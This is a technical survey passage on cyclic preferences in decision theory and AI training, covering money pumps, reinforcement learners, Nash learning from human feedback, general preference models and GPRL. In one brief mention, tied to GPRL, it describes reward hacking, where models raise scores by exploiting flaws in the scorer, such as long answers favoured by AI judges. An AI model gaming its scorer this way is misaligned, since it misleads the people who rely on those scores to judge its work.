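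The first premise fails for continuity. An agent that violates this axiom may pay a penny to avoid a bad outcome no matter how small its probability, which is strange but not a guaranteed loss. This objection doesn't help an agent with cyclic preferences, because Bales accepts that money pumps work against agents that violate transitivity.

His case against the second premise matters more here. Developers will work hard to make advanced systems competent, but this may not remove exploitable preferences. Company boards also face strong competitive pressure, and many still decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles. Either nobody exploits those cycles much or majority voting has benefits that outweigh the losses.

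Bales thinks the same may be true of AI. To exploit a cycle, someone has to know the system's preferences, want to take advantage of them and have the right things to trade. A trader who has none of a rare mineral can't exploit a cycle of preferences over it. Consistent preferences also don't protect against fraud, threats or better information, which are the usual ways of taking advantage of someone.

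Removing a cycle has disadvantages too. It takes effort that could go into something else, such as understanding financial markets better, and full consistency requires a great deal of computation. Bales also considers a system that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and is helping to train its successor. To make the successor consistent, the system would have to leave out or reverse at least one of these preferences. If the successor prefers A to C, it will pay to exchange C for A. The first system prefers C, so it regards this as paying to make things worse.

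Bales objects to the claim that a competent system is guaranteed to have no cycles. None of this shows that cycles will survive in advanced systems, and he doesn't claim that it does. A system that handles money among hostile traders would have much more reason to avoid them than one that summarises documents.

The third premise fails because, without limits on what utilities can depend on, any behaviour maximises expected utility for some utility function. Suppose an agent pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get an apple back. Its choices are consistent if it most wanted a banana at the first moment, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third. Bales proposes finding independent grounds for limiting which utility functions a system might have. An experimenter who offers choices between lotteries can do something similar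 by defining the outcomes as final sums of money, so that a cycle counts as a violation.

Bales ends with a weaker prediction, that the risk of exploitation will push AI systems towards expected-utility maximisation mostly in situations they are likely to meet, and especially where someone might exploit them. This prediction gives little reason to expect consistency from an agent trained only on single choices between gambles, because the agent never meets a trader during training and so loses nothing by having a cycle.

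### Running the trades on a trained agent

There seems to be no published experiment in which a trader runs a money pump on a trained agent. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024) comes closest, with a test of cyclic preferences, which were chosen because they allow very simple pumps. The test gives a language model a problem involving several resources and asks, for each pair, which resource it would rather have one unit of. It then asks whether the model wants to change its preferences to remove a particular cycle. The test measures how many cycles the model has and how often it chooses to remove them. A model might still accept the trades after saying it would remove a cycle, or refuse to pay even though it keeps the cycle.

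*LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* argues that language models must be exploitable because predicting the next word guarantees intransitive preferences. This kind of argument does not show how often a trader would find a usable cycle. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* found that the models it tested rarely produced one.

An experiment with real trades would need controls. A language model that agrees to every offer would lose £2.70 on A, B and C without having any preferences among them. To detect this, the experimenter could also offer the swaps in the opposite direction, from A to B, B to C and C to A. An agent with the cycle would refuse each of these swaps even if they were free, while one that agrees to everything would lose money in both directions. An agent that answers at random would complete the three swaps one time in eight, so the experimenter would also have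 to repeat the series.

In the Upfront Money Pump, a model might pay the first 90p because it misunderstood the offer. The experimenter could check by offering to let it keep A for 90p, with no offers to follow. If it still paid, its cyclic preferences could not be the reason.

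## Reinforcement learners whose preferences can cycle

A money pump works only on an agent that already has cyclic preferences. In reinforcement learning, the learning rule could produce such an agent even when the rewards are ordinary sums of money. The objective could also produce one if the designer judges the agent by whether it does better than a rival.

### A learner that remembers one payoff

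Perepelitsa (2019), in *A model of discrete choice based on reinforcement learning under short-term memory*, analyses an agent that chooses between two lotteries over and over again and remembers only its last payoff. The agent also has a bias towards each lottery, equal to that lottery's average payoff, and this bias never fades. Write m_X and m_Y for the two averages. If the agent has just chosen X and received x, its strengths of response are

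U_X = m_X + x and U_Y = m_Y

The agent makes its next choice by a *softmax*, which turns strengths into probabilities:

P(choose X) = exp(U_X/β) / (exp(U_X/β) + exp(U_Y/β))

The number β sets how random the agent's choice is, from nearly always picking the stronger response when β is small to almost a coin toss when it is large. The agent is likely to stay with a lottery after a good payoff and to switch after a bad one. In the general version of the model, the agent remembers its last k choices and adds to each lottery's bias the average payoff that lottery gave over those choices.

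With a memory of one payoff, the chance that the agent leaves X after choosing it is

P(leave X) = E[1 / (1 + exp((X + m_X − m_Y)/β))]

In the long run the agent must switch from X to Y as often as from Y to X. If f(X) and f(Y) are the shares of choices that go to each lottery,

f(X) × P(leave X) = f(Y) × P(leave Y)

So the agent chooses X more often than Y exactly when it is less likely to leave X than to leave Y. Perepelitsa counts this as a preference for X.

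When the two averages are equal, they cancel, and the chance of leaving X depends only on X's own payoffs. Each lottery then has a single score, so the preferences cannot cycle. The agent behaves like an expected-utility maximiser with the utility function 1/(1 + exp(−x/β)), which is S-shaped, like the utility function of an agent whose target is probably close to its present wealth.

When the averages differ, the agent in effect adds the difference to every payoff of the lottery with the higher average and subtracts it from every payoff of the other. The size of this adjustment depends on the rival, which leaves room for a cycle. Perepelitsa proves that cycles exist without giving one in numbers, but they are easy to construct. Let β be £1, and take these lotteries:

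- X pays £1 for certain
- Y gains £4 or loses £2, with equal probability
- Z gains £24 with probability 1/4 and otherwise loses £4

The averages are £1 for X and Y, and £3 for Z.

| Comparison | Chance of leaving the first | Chance of leaving the second | Share of choices for the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| X against Y | 0.27 | 0.45 | 63% |
| Y against Z | 0.55 | 0.66 | 55% |
| Z against X | 0.66 | 0.73 | 53% |

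The agent prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Z's higher average makes the agent treat the payoffs of X and Y as £2 lower. X's £1 becomes a loss of £1, so the agent's chance of staying with X drops from 0.73 to 0.27. Y's payoffs become a gain of £2 and a loss of £4, which lie on flatter parts of the S-curve, so the chance of staying with Y drops only from 0.55 to 0.45.

The most-probable-winner rule does not explain this cycle, because it ranks Z last and is indifferent between X and Y. Z loses to each of them three-quarters of the time, and X and Y are equally likely to beat each other.

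An experimenter could easily miss the cycle. The three shares violate weak stochastic transitivity, but they add up to about 1.7, well below the triangle inequality's limit of 2. That test therefore doesn't rule out that the agent draws one of several consistent rankings for each choice, although it has no rankings at all. If the experimenter offered all three lotteries at once, the agent would choose Z most often, about 45% of the time, even though it prefers Y to Z when offered only those two.

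Perepelitsa's agent never prefers a lottery to one that stochastically dominates it, so its choices are not simply erratic. Its preferences cycle because it forgets past payoffs. As its memory gets longer, the remembered payoffs average out, each lottery's strength settles at a fixed number, and the agent ranks lotteries by their average payoff.

This is a theoretical result about a very simple learner, and Perepelitsa did not test it on people or trained programs. Standard reinforcement-learning algorithms make small adjustments over many trials, so they are closer to the agent with a long memory. The model shows that ordinary rewards do not guarantee consistent choices, but it is weak evidence that today's systems have cyclic preferences.

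### Comparing whole histories

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer gives each step a reward, and a policy's value is the average total reward it earns. Choosing the rewards can be hard. Gilbert, Zanuttini and colleagues (2016), in *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning with Skew-Symmetric Bilinear Utilities*, give the example of a car racing against the clock. Driving faster saves time but makes the car more likely to leave the track and be eliminated. The designer has to decide how large the penalty for elimination should be, and different penalties lead to very different driving.

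It is easier to say which of two races went better. Finishing beats being eliminated, and a fast finish beats a slow one. A *history* is the sequence of states and actions in one run, and a designer who can compare histories can also compare policies. Let h be a history that policy π produces, and h′ an independent one from policy π′. Then π is at least as good as π′ when

P(h is at least as good as h′) ≥ P(h′ is at least as good as h)

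This is the most-probable-winner rule applied to histories instead of sums of money. Weng (2017), in *From Preference-Based to Multiobjective Sequential Decision-Making*, considers it particularly suitable for competitions. He also thinks it may suit an agent that will face a problem only a few times, because a long-run average may be a poor guide in that case.

The rule's cycles come with it. Gilbert and colleagues illustrate them with three dice, which I will call red, blue and green:

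- Red shows 4 on five faces and 1 on the other
- Blue shows 3 on five faces and 6 on the other
- Green shows 2 on three faces and 5 on three

The higher roll wins. Red beats blue with probability 25/36, blue beats green with probability 21/36, and green beats red with probability 21/36.

### Why policy iteration may never finish

*Policy iteration* is a standard way to find the best policy. It alternates between working out the value of the current policy in every state and switching to actions that would improve on it (Buffet, Pietquin and Weng, 2020, *Reinforcement Learning*). With ordinary rewards, each new policy is at least as good as the last in every state, so the process can't return to a policy it has already improved on, and it eventually reaches the best one.

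In 2012 Fürnkranz and colleagues proposed a version that compares policies by their histories. Buffet and colleagues point out that "best policy" is then not well defined, because the comparisons can cycle. In the dice game, an agent that starts with red would improve with each switch as it moved to green, then to blue, then back to red.

Weng describes several ways to deal with cycles. Some researchers assume that the preferences are consistent enough to rule them out. Others borrow scoring methods from elections, such as Borda's rule, which here scores each die by its average chance of beating the others. Red gets 0.56, green 0.50 and blue 0.44, so red comes first, even though it loses to green more often than not. A third group looks for the best random mixture of policies.

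### The best mixture of policies

Gilbert, Spanjaard and colleagues took this last approach in *Solving MDPs with Skew Symmetric Bilinear Utility Functions* (2015). They compared policies using SSB utility, Fishburn's method of scoring pairs of outcomes, and looked for a minimax winner among the mixtures of policies.

For the dice, the best mixture is to throw red and blue with probability 3/13 each and green with probability 7/13. Each die's probability is proportional to the winning margin between the other two, so green has the highest probability because red beats blue by the widest margin.

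To find such a mixture, the agent needs to work out its best reply to a given rival, which is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. Suppose the rival throws red two-thirds of the time and blue one-third. A roll of 4 then wins with probability 7/18 and loses with probability 1/18, so the agent can treat it as a reward of 6/18, the difference between the two. With a reward of this kind for each roll, the agent maximises its average reward as usual, and its best reply to this rival is red.

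The 2015 method, called a *double oracle*, starts with a few policies, finds the best mixture of them, adds the best reply to that mixture, and repeats. It requires full knowledge of how the environment behaves, and it must store every policy in the mixture, which may contain very many.

Gilbert and colleagues based their 2016 method on *fictitious play*, in which the agent always chooses the best reply to its own past choices. An agent that throws red first will then throw green four times, blue three times, and red again for a longer run. It never settles on one die, but each die's share of the throws approaches its share in the best mixture. They combined fictitious play with *Q-learning*, which estimates the value of each action by trial and error, so the agent no longer has to know the environment in advance. They proved that their algorithm converges to a nearly optimal policy.

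Someone who watched such an agent briefly would see a clear favourite, and a different one if they watched again later. This instability comes from the training process, which approaches a stable mixture.

Letting the agent choose at random also makes the best plan easier to compute. Gilbert and Spanjaard (2017), in *Complexity of Solving Decision Trees with Skew-Symmetric Bilinear Utility*, studied problems that branch at each decision and chance event. Finding the best plan that uses no randomness is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast on all large cases. If the agent may randomise, the computing time grows only as a polynomial in the size of the problem.

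### Markov decision contests

These methods compare outcomes at the end of a task, but some tasks have no natural end. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, give the example of conversations with language models, which can be any length. They propose a model called the *Markov decision contest*, in which the agent compares individual moments.

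A moment is a state together with the action the agent takes in it. The *preference margin* M(i, j) scores pairs of moments in the same way that Fishburn's φ scores pairs of outcomes. Let x(i) be the share of time that one policy spends in moment i in the long run, and x′(j) the share that another policy spends in moment j. The first policy does at least as well as the second when

Σ x(i) x′(j) M(i, j) ≥ 0

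where the sum covers all pairs of moments. A policy is optimal if it does at least as well as every other. If M(i, j) is just the difference between two rewards, the contest becomes an ordinary problem of maximising average reward.

Comparing moments can rank two policies differently from comparing histories. Suppose one policy earns 1 point at every step, while a second earns 10 points at 40% of steps and nothing at the rest. If M counts only which moment earns more, the first policy wins 60% of the comparisons. But the second policy averages 4 points per step, so over a long history it will almost certainly earn more in total.

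Colaço Carr and colleagues give an example in which M has cycles. A designer judges a robot by its position, speed and stability, and prefers whichever moment is better on two of the three. Suppose three ways of moving rank as follows:

| | Position | Speed | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gait 1 | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| Gait 2 | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |
| Gait 3 | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |

Gait 1 beats gait 3 on position and speed, gait 3 beats gait 2 on position and stability, and gait 2 beats gait 1 on speed and stability.

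### Why the agent needs no memory

Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that an agent in such a contest always has an optimal policy that is *stationary*, meaning it uses the same action probabilities every time the agent visits a given state. The agent therefore gains nothing from remembering its past actions and varying its behaviour accordingly.

The proof starts from the fact that the criterion depends only on the share of time a policy spends in each moment. In the dice game, an agent with memory could throw red three times, blue three times and green seven times in every 13 throws. An agent without memory can get the same shares by choosing at random with probabilities 3/13, 3/13 and 7/13. The criterion rates the two equally because it compares moments drawn independently from each policy, so a rival can't exploit the fixed order.

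The same holds with many states, provided that every fixed, non-random policy eventually settles into a single set of recurring states, wherever it starts. A policy without memory can then achieve any shares that a policy with memory can. Its probability of taking an action in a state is the time the policy with memory spends taking that action there, divided by the total time it spends in that state. Any mixture of achievable shares is also achievable, so the minimax theorem guarantees that some policy is unbeaten.

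Ordinary problems always have an optimal policy that is stationary and uses no randomness, but a contest may require randomness, as the dice game does for an agent without memory.

### Solving a contest exactly

A contest is a game between policies, but there can be too many policies to solve it by listing all the non-random ones and finding the best mixture. With 100 states and three actions in each, there are 3¹⁰⁰ non-random policies, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷.

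Colaço Carr and colleagues instead treat the shares of time as the unknowns. The shares must add up to 1, and the agent must enter each state as often as it leaves it. These conditions are linear, and so is the requirement that no rival policy wins by more than a given margin. Finding the best shares is therefore a *linear program*, a type of problem that computers solve efficiently. With S states and A actions, the program has SA + S + 1 variables and 2SA + S + 1 constraints, or 401 variables and 701 constraints for 100 states and three actions.

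The time needed grows polynomially in SA, as it does for ordinary average-reward problems. Allowing cyclic preferences therefore doesn't put the problem in a harder class, and Colaço Carr and colleagues call this surprising.

### Hedged Policy Iteration

Even this program becomes impractical when there are very many states. For larger problems, Colaço Carr and colleagues propose *Hedged Policy Iteration* (HPI), which repairs the method that went in circles with the dice. It starts with equal probabilities for all actions and repeats these steps:

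1. Measure how much time the current policy spends in each moment.
2. For each action in each state, estimate Q, which measures how much better the moments that follow are than the policy's typical moments.
3. Multiply the action's probability by exp(ηQ), where η is a small positive number, and rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

After K rounds, HPI returns a policy whose shares of time equal the average over all rounds. Averaging matters because the current policy may keep cycling, as in fictitious play, so the last policy might favour red heavily and lose to green.

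The *optimality gap* of a policy is the largest average margin by which any rival can beat it. For HPI, it is at most

4 × M_max × τ × √(log A / K)

where M_max bounds the size of the preference margins, and τ is larger when policies take longer to settle into their long-run behaviour. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. The proof also requires that the agent's behaviour not lock into a fixed rhythm of states.

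### Thirteen tasks for simulated robots

Colaço Carr and colleagues tested two versions of HPI that use neural networks. One, HPI-Clip, limits how far the policy can change in each round. They compared both with SPPO, an earlier algorithm by Swamy and colleagues that compares whole runs. All three algorithms controlled simulated robots in 13 tasks, with ten training runs per task.

Only two of the tasks had cyclic preferences. The other 11 came from a standard collection and used differences in reward, so their preferences could not cycle. The table gives the number of tasks in which one algorithm learned more efficiently than another and their 95% confidence intervals did not overlap.

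| | HPI better than SPPO | SPPO better than HPI | HPI-Clip better than SPPO | SPPO better than HPI-Clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 tasks with ordinary rewards | 6 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| 2 tasks with cyclic preferences | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The advantage probably has little to do with cycles. SPPO averages its comparisons over a whole run, which makes it hard to tell which actions helped. When Colaço Carr and colleagues varied the number of steps it averaged over, averaging over more steps made performance worse in most environments.

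The two cyclic tasks show more about what such an objective teaches. In one, a two-legged walker is at each moment mainly high, fast or stable. High beats fast, fast beats stable, and stable beats high. The main text describes this as a best-two-of-three rule, but the code compares only the dominant features, as in rock-paper-scissors. The optimal policy spends a third of its time in each, and training moved the walkers towards this balance.

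In the other task, a jointed arm gets 30% of its score for having its fingertip farther from the centre than the rival's, and 70% for being ahead of the rival anticlockwise. Every angle loses to one slightly further anticlockwise, so the best policy moves the fingertip in a circle. The trained arms drew larger circles as their estimated optimality gaps shrank.

Colaço Carr and colleagues estimated these gaps by training a new rival against each policy and measuring how well the rival did. A better rival might have revealed a larger gap, so they also checked the robots' movements.

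### Whether the trained agent has a cycle

The arm follows a fixed policy that gives the same action probabilities whenever it is in the same position, so its circular motion is not a cycle of preferences. The designer's comparisons are cyclic, and training turned them into this policy.

Such an agent could even show a consistent ranking. Suppose an agent has learned the best mixture of dice, and an experimenter then offers it only two of the three. If the agent keeps their probabilities in the same proportion, it chooses green over red 70% of the time, green over blue 70% of the time, and red and blue equally often. These choices rank green first and the other two equal, but the training objective ranks blue above green, so an experimenter who inferred the objective from the choices would get that comparison backwards.

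The agent's training included no choices between two dice, and Colaço Carr and colleagues did not offer their robots such choices. Training that included them would probably give a different result. Suppose that in each round the agent chooses between two of the three dice, an opponent throws the other die in the pair, and the agent earns 1 point if it rolls higher. The state now includes the pair on offer, so the agent can learn a separate choice for each pair. The best policy is to choose red over blue, blue over green and green over red.

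This agent has an ordinary reward and a deterministic policy, yet its choices between dice form a cycle. Like the broker who competes for a reward, it has good reason to choose this way while it has an opponent. To find out whether it had acquired a preference for the die more likely to win, an experimenter would have to remove the opponent and make the agent's reward the number it rolled.

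## Language models trained to win comparisons

In the robot tasks, a formula decided which moment was better. No formula can do this for a language model's answers, so developers ask people to pick the better of two answers to a prompt. The usual way to train on these judgments, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), first turns them into a single score for each answer. Some newer methods use the comparisons directly, partly because people's judgments may contain cycles.

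### One score per answer

After people have compared many pairs of answers, the developer trains a *reward model* to give each answer a score that fits their choices. Most developers use the *Bradley–Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(y beats y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y′))))

Here r(y) is the score of answer y. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred, and a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance. Chess ratings work in much the same way. The developer then trains the language model to raise the average score of its answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. One reason for the penalty is that the scores are less reliable for answers unlike those that people compared.

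A model trained this way maximises expected utility, with the score as the utility, so the sizes of the gaps between scores matter. Training a model to win comparisons can give a different result even when there is no cycle. Munos and colleagues consider three answers that score 0, 0.69 and 2.2, which I will call weak, fair and strong. Suppose the language model can give the strong answer only if it gives the weak one twice as often. This mixture scores 0.73 on average, compared with 0.69 for always giving the fair answer, so training for the score favours the mixture. But the fair answer beats the weak one two-thirds of the time and the strong one 18% of the time, so it wins 50.5% of comparisons with the mixture.

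### What a fitted score does to a cycle

A single score per answer cannot represent a cycle, but the fitting procedure still produces scores from cyclic data. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each two-thirds of the time. The best-fitting scores make each answer's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. If people compare all three pairs equally often, each answer wins half its comparisons, so all three get the same score and the reward model predicts 50% for every pair.

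The result is worse if some comparisons are missing. Suppose nobody compares C with A. A's fitted score is then higher than B's by log 2, or about 0.7, and B's is higher than C's by the same amount. The reward model therefore predicts that A beats C 80% of the time, although C would win two-thirds of the time. Leaving out a different pair would give a different answer the highest score.

Munos and colleagues point out that a reward model's scores depend on which answers people compared. A model that takes both answers as input only has to learn the probability that people prefer one to the other, although with limited data it too will be less accurate on unfamiliar pairs.

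They also describe a population of three groups, each of which has one definite preference and is otherwise indifferent. Suppose 30% of people prefer A to B, 35% prefer B to C, and 35% prefer C to A. If indifferent people choose at random, A beats B 65% of the time, B beats C 67.5% of the time, and C beats A 67.5% of the time. B gets the highest score by a small margin, so without the penalty, RLHF produces a model that always gives B. If the first group grew to 36% and the others shrank to 32% each, the model would always give A.

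The minimax winner changes much less. It gives A, B and C with probabilities of 35%, 35% and 30% in the first population, and 32%, 32% and 36% in the second. Munos and colleagues consider this a better reflection of the population's diversity. The advantage is limited, though, because the mixture wins only half its comparisons with a model that always gives B, even though no model can beat it. RLHF's penalty would also usually keep some of the other answers in use anyway.

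### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos and colleagues call their alternative *Nash learning from human feedback*. It replaces the reward model with a *preference model*, which takes a prompt and two answers and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person would prefer the first. A developer can build a preference model by starting with a language model that already compares answers when prompted and training it further on people's choices.

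The method treats training as a game between two policies, π and π′. Each writes an answer to the same prompt, and the preference model gives the probability that the first answer wins. P(π ≻ π′) is the average of this probability over prompts and answers. The aim is to find the policy whose lowest winning probability against any rival is as high as possible:

π* = arg max over π of (min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′))

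This policy is the minimax winner among language models. When both players use it, neither can gain by switching, which makes it a *Nash equilibrium*. Munos and colleagues add a penalty for moving away from the original model, as RLHF does, and multiply it by a number τ. They prove that the game with penalties has exactly one equilibrium.

Their algorithm, Nash-MD, repeats two steps. It first builds an opponent by pulling the current model π slightly back towards the original model μ:

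opponent(y) ∝ π(y)^(1 − ητ) × μ(y)^(ητ)

The symbol ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1, and η sets the size of the step. The algorithm then makes each answer more or less likely according to how well it does against this opponent:

new π(y) ∝ opponent(y) × exp(η × P(y ≻ opponent))

The table shows one update for the cycle in which each answer beats the next two-thirds of the time. The original model gives all three answers equally often, η is 1, and τ is 0.1.

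| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 60.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Opponent | 57.3% | 21.3% | 21.3% |
| Chance of beating the opponent | 50% | 44% | 56% |
| Updated model | 57.3% | 20.1% | 22.6% |

C gains because it beats A, the current favourite. If C became the favourite, B would gain next. Such updates can keep circling the equilibrium unless the model is also pulled towards the original model. Munos and colleagues prove that, with this pull, the model's distance from the equilibrium after T updates is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)), so the latest model itself approaches the equilibrium. In fictitious play, only the average of all past policies approaches it, and storing many copies of a large language model would take a lot of memory.

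A real language model can give far too many answers to list, so the practical version samples one answer from the current model and one from the opponent, and the preference model compares them. If the first answer has more than a 50% chance of winning, training makes that answer more likely, subject to the penalty. The developer chooses how much of the original model to mix into the opponent.

### Summaries of Reddit posts in 2023

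Munos and colleagues tested the method in 2023 on summaries of Reddit posts, with Google's PaLM 2 as the judge. PaLM 2 is long out of date, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

All the trained models beat the original at least 94% of the time. The best version of Nash-MD, which gave the original model a weight of 12.5% in the opponent, beat the RLHF model in 59.8% of comparisons. A version that played only against itself won 48.9%, and one that played only against the original model won 14.8%. Replacing the score therefore did not guarantee improvement, and the results depended heavily on the choice of opponent. Munos and colleagues say they did not aim to show that either approach was superior, since the comparison also depends on how good the reward model and the preference model are.

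The judge's verdicts contain a cycle. The RLHF model beat the self-play model 51.1% of the time, the self-play model beat a model averaged over training 51.2% of the time, and the averaged model beat the RLHF model 51.0% of the time. Margins this small could easily be noise.

### Answers as vectors

A preference model that reads two answers at once needs 4,950 evaluations to compare every pair among 100 answers, while a reward model needs only 100. The order of the two answers can also affect its prediction. In *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) propose a *General Preference Model* (GPM) that avoids both problems. It gives each answer a vector, or list of numbers, and calculates the comparison from the two vectors.

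In the simplest version, each answer has two numbers, v = (a, b). The score for answer i over answer j is

s(i, j) = vᵢᵀ R vⱼ = bᵢaⱼ − aᵢbⱼ

where R is the skew-symmetric matrix with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). The order of the answers therefore makes no difference. The Bradley–Terry formula then turns s into a probability, with s in place of the difference between two scores. If a is 1 for every answer, s is simply bᵢ − bⱼ, and the GPM becomes an ordinary reward model.

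If a can vary, three answers can form a cycle. Place their vectors at equal distances around a circle:

- A = (−0.5, 0.87)
- B = (1, 0)
- C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The score for A over B is 0.87 × 1 − (−0.5) × 0 = 0.87. The scores for B over C and C over A are also 0.87, so each answer beats the next with probability 70%. Shrinking all three vectors to about half their length would lower that probability to 5/9, the same as for the three lotteries.

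This is Fishburn's skew-symmetric bilinear utility, with vectors that a language model has learned. A GPM can add up the scores from several two-number blocks, and Zhang and colleagues prove that with enough blocks it can represent any set of pairwise scores.

They tested this on four sets of cyclic comparisons built from UltraFeedback, a collection of answers. In one set, honesty beat truthfulness, truthfulness beat helpfulness and helpfulness beat honesty. The GPM predicted every comparison correctly, while Bradley–Terry reward models got between 50% and 62.9% right. A single ranking can agree with only two of the three comparisons in a cycle, so if each kind was equally common, no Bradley–Terry model could have exceeded 67%. The test shows that a GPM can learn cycles, but it doesn't measure how common they are in people's judgments.

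The GPM also did better than a reward model on RewardBench, a standard test of picking the better of two answers. It scored 82.3% against 74.9% with a small base model, and 91.9% against 90.6% with a larger one. Cycles can't explain this improvement, because RewardBench pairs one good answer with one bad one, and a model that gives each answer a single score could in principle get every pair right. The extra numbers the GPM gives each answer may make it easier to train or more flexible.

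### Training on the vectors

Zhang and colleagues then used the GPM to train a language model to maximise the average of s, the logarithm of the odds of winning, rather than the probability of winning. Suppose one answer beats each of three rivals 60% of the time, while another beats the first rival 99% of the time and each of the others 30% of the time. The first answer has the higher average probability of winning (60% against 53%), but the second has the higher average log-odds (0.97 against 0.41). The method therefore gives extra weight to near-certain wins, unlike the most-probable-winner rule.

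In AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with its own. After three rounds of training with the larger GPM, the language model won 41.5% of comparisons, against 38.6% for one trained with a Bradley–Terry reward model. But its answers were much longer, averaging 3,249 tokens (word fragments) against 1,969, and AI judges tend to favour long answers. After a correction for length, the GPM-trained model did slightly worse than the other, at 39.0% against 40.4%.

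### General Preference Reinforcement Learning

Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, published in May 2026, try to prevent this kind of *reward hacking*, in which a model gets higher scores by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Their method, GPRL, adapts GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek's R1, which scores several answers to the same prompt relative to one another. GPRL works as follows:

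1. The language model writes eight answers to a prompt, and a GPM with three blocks gives three scores to each pair.
2. For each block, the method averages an answer's scores against the other seven.
3. It rescales these averages so that each block has the same spread across the eight answers.
4. It adds up the three rescaled numbers. Training makes answers with a positive total more likely and those with a negative total less likely.

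The rescaling prevents a block with large scores, perhaps one that tracks length, from deciding everything. A controller also monitors how much of the variation between answers comes from each block. If one block's share grows too much, the controller lowers that block's weight and strengthens the penalty for moving away from the original model.

All the methods in the table started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta released in 2024. SimPO trains directly on comparisons, without a reward model.

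| Benchmark | GRPO with a Bradley–Terry score | Best other baseline | GPRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length | 41.9% | 44.7% (SimPO) | 56.5% |
| Arena-Hard v2 | 0.8% | 1.0% (SimPO) | 1.3% |
| MT-Bench, out of 10 | 7.69 | 8.12 (self-play with a GPM) | 8.33 |
| WildBench, out of 100 | 35.4 | 37.1 (SimPO) | 38.0 |

GPRL came first on all four benchmarks, but only its gain on AlpacaEval is large. Its answers on AlpacaEval averaged 1,600 tokens, shorter than those of any other method that used a reward model or a GPM. An AI judge chose the AlpacaEval winners, so the gain may not mean that people would like the answers more.

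### Whether the gains come from cycles

Umer and colleagues present the GPM's ability to represent cycles as one of its advantages, but their results suggest that it contributed little. Two earlier training methods did worse on the length-corrected test with a GPM than with a Bradley–Terry score, so a scorer that allows cycles did not help by itself.

Most of GPRL's gain over GRPO with an ordinary score came from adding blocks beyond the first, even though one block can already represent the cycle of A, B and C. With one block, GPRL won 44.2%, only 2.3 points more than GRPO. It won 51.9% with two blocks, 56.5% with three and 55.7% with six. Extra blocks can represent more complicated cycles, but they can also measure separate qualities, such as accuracy and style, that people rank consistently.

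The training step also discards much of the information about cycles, because it gives each answer a single total. In a group with one copy each of A, B and C, every answer beats one rival and loses to the other by the same margin, so all three totals are zero. The cycle affects training only when some answers are more common than others. With six copies of A and one each of B and C, C gets a positive total and B a negative one.

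Other parts of the method also had large effects. Rescaling all blocks together instead of separately lowered the AlpacaEval result from 56.5% to 52.3% and lengthened the answers to 2,104 tokens. Switching off the controller lowered the result to 52.8% after three passes through the training prompts, and after five passes the gap between runs with and without the controller was almost nine points.

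However, the controller's contribution is hard to judge. After two passes, the run without it was two points ahead. After three passes, that run's drift measure was 0.11, below the 0.2 at which the controller would have acted. The drift may have crossed the threshold briefly, or some of the difference may be chance variation between runs.

Umer and colleagues did not compare their method with three ordinary reward models trained for separate qualities and used with the same rescaling and controller. That comparison would have isolated the effect of cycles. They also did not test how well the GPM predicted people's cyclic judgments. Their results are much stronger evidence for scoring several qualities separately than for modelling cycles.

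### Language models choosing among options with cyclic win rates

A language model may also encounter cycles in its environment. Xia, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Beyond Numeric Rewards* with a *dueling bandit*, a task in which an agent repeatedly picks two options and learns only which one won. The models had no further training, but they received a summary of the duels so far before each choice.

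The model chose among five options and was told in the prompt that one of them would beat each of the others more than half the time. In the cyclic versions, this was option 5, which won 80% of its duels in the easier version and 60% in the harder one. Among the other four, option 1 beat option 2, 2 beat 3 and 3 beat 4, each with probability 80%, and 4 beat 1 with probability 60%. The model earned more for picking stronger options, so the best plan was to find option 5 and then pick it twice in every round.

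Xia and colleagues tried five models but ran only GPT-4 Turbo on the cyclic versions. When the win rates were consistent, GPT-4 Turbo quickly found the best option and kept including it in its pairs. It beat nine standard algorithms on a measure that counts only the better of the two picks. With cyclic win rates, it again started well but could not keep it up over 2,000 rounds.

Xia and colleagues attribute the decline to a poor understanding of cyclic structures. A cycle could mislead a model in the harder version, where option 1 beats option 2 more often than option 5 does. But GPT-4 Turbo also did worse in the long run with ten consistently ranked options, so cycles are not the only possible cause. It tended to settle quickly on a few options that had won their first duels. Even with consistently ranked options, it often failed to commit to a single winner, and when asked, it responded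 that an option could not duel itself.

The results are weak evidence about current systems because these models are several generations old and Xia and colleagues ran each language-model experiment only five times. The experiments also measure how well a model learns cyclic facts, not whether its preferences are cyclic. An agent with consistent preferences would still have to learn that option 4 beats option 1.

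### Whether the trained model's own choices cycle

Munos and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Umer and colleagues measured the quality of their trained models' answers, but none tested whether the training made a model's own choices more cyclic.

There is reason to expect little effect. If the judgments form a cycle, the equilibrium is a fixed policy, as in a Markov decision contest. Here that policy is a mixture of answers, and the language model never has to choose between two answers shown to it.

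The preference model is more likely to acquire a cycle, because its training consists of comparing pairs. Zhang and colleagues' GPM acquired one, reproducing all the cyclic comparisons. However, it was predicting judgments in its training data, and a system can predict a cycle in other people's choices without choosing that way itself.

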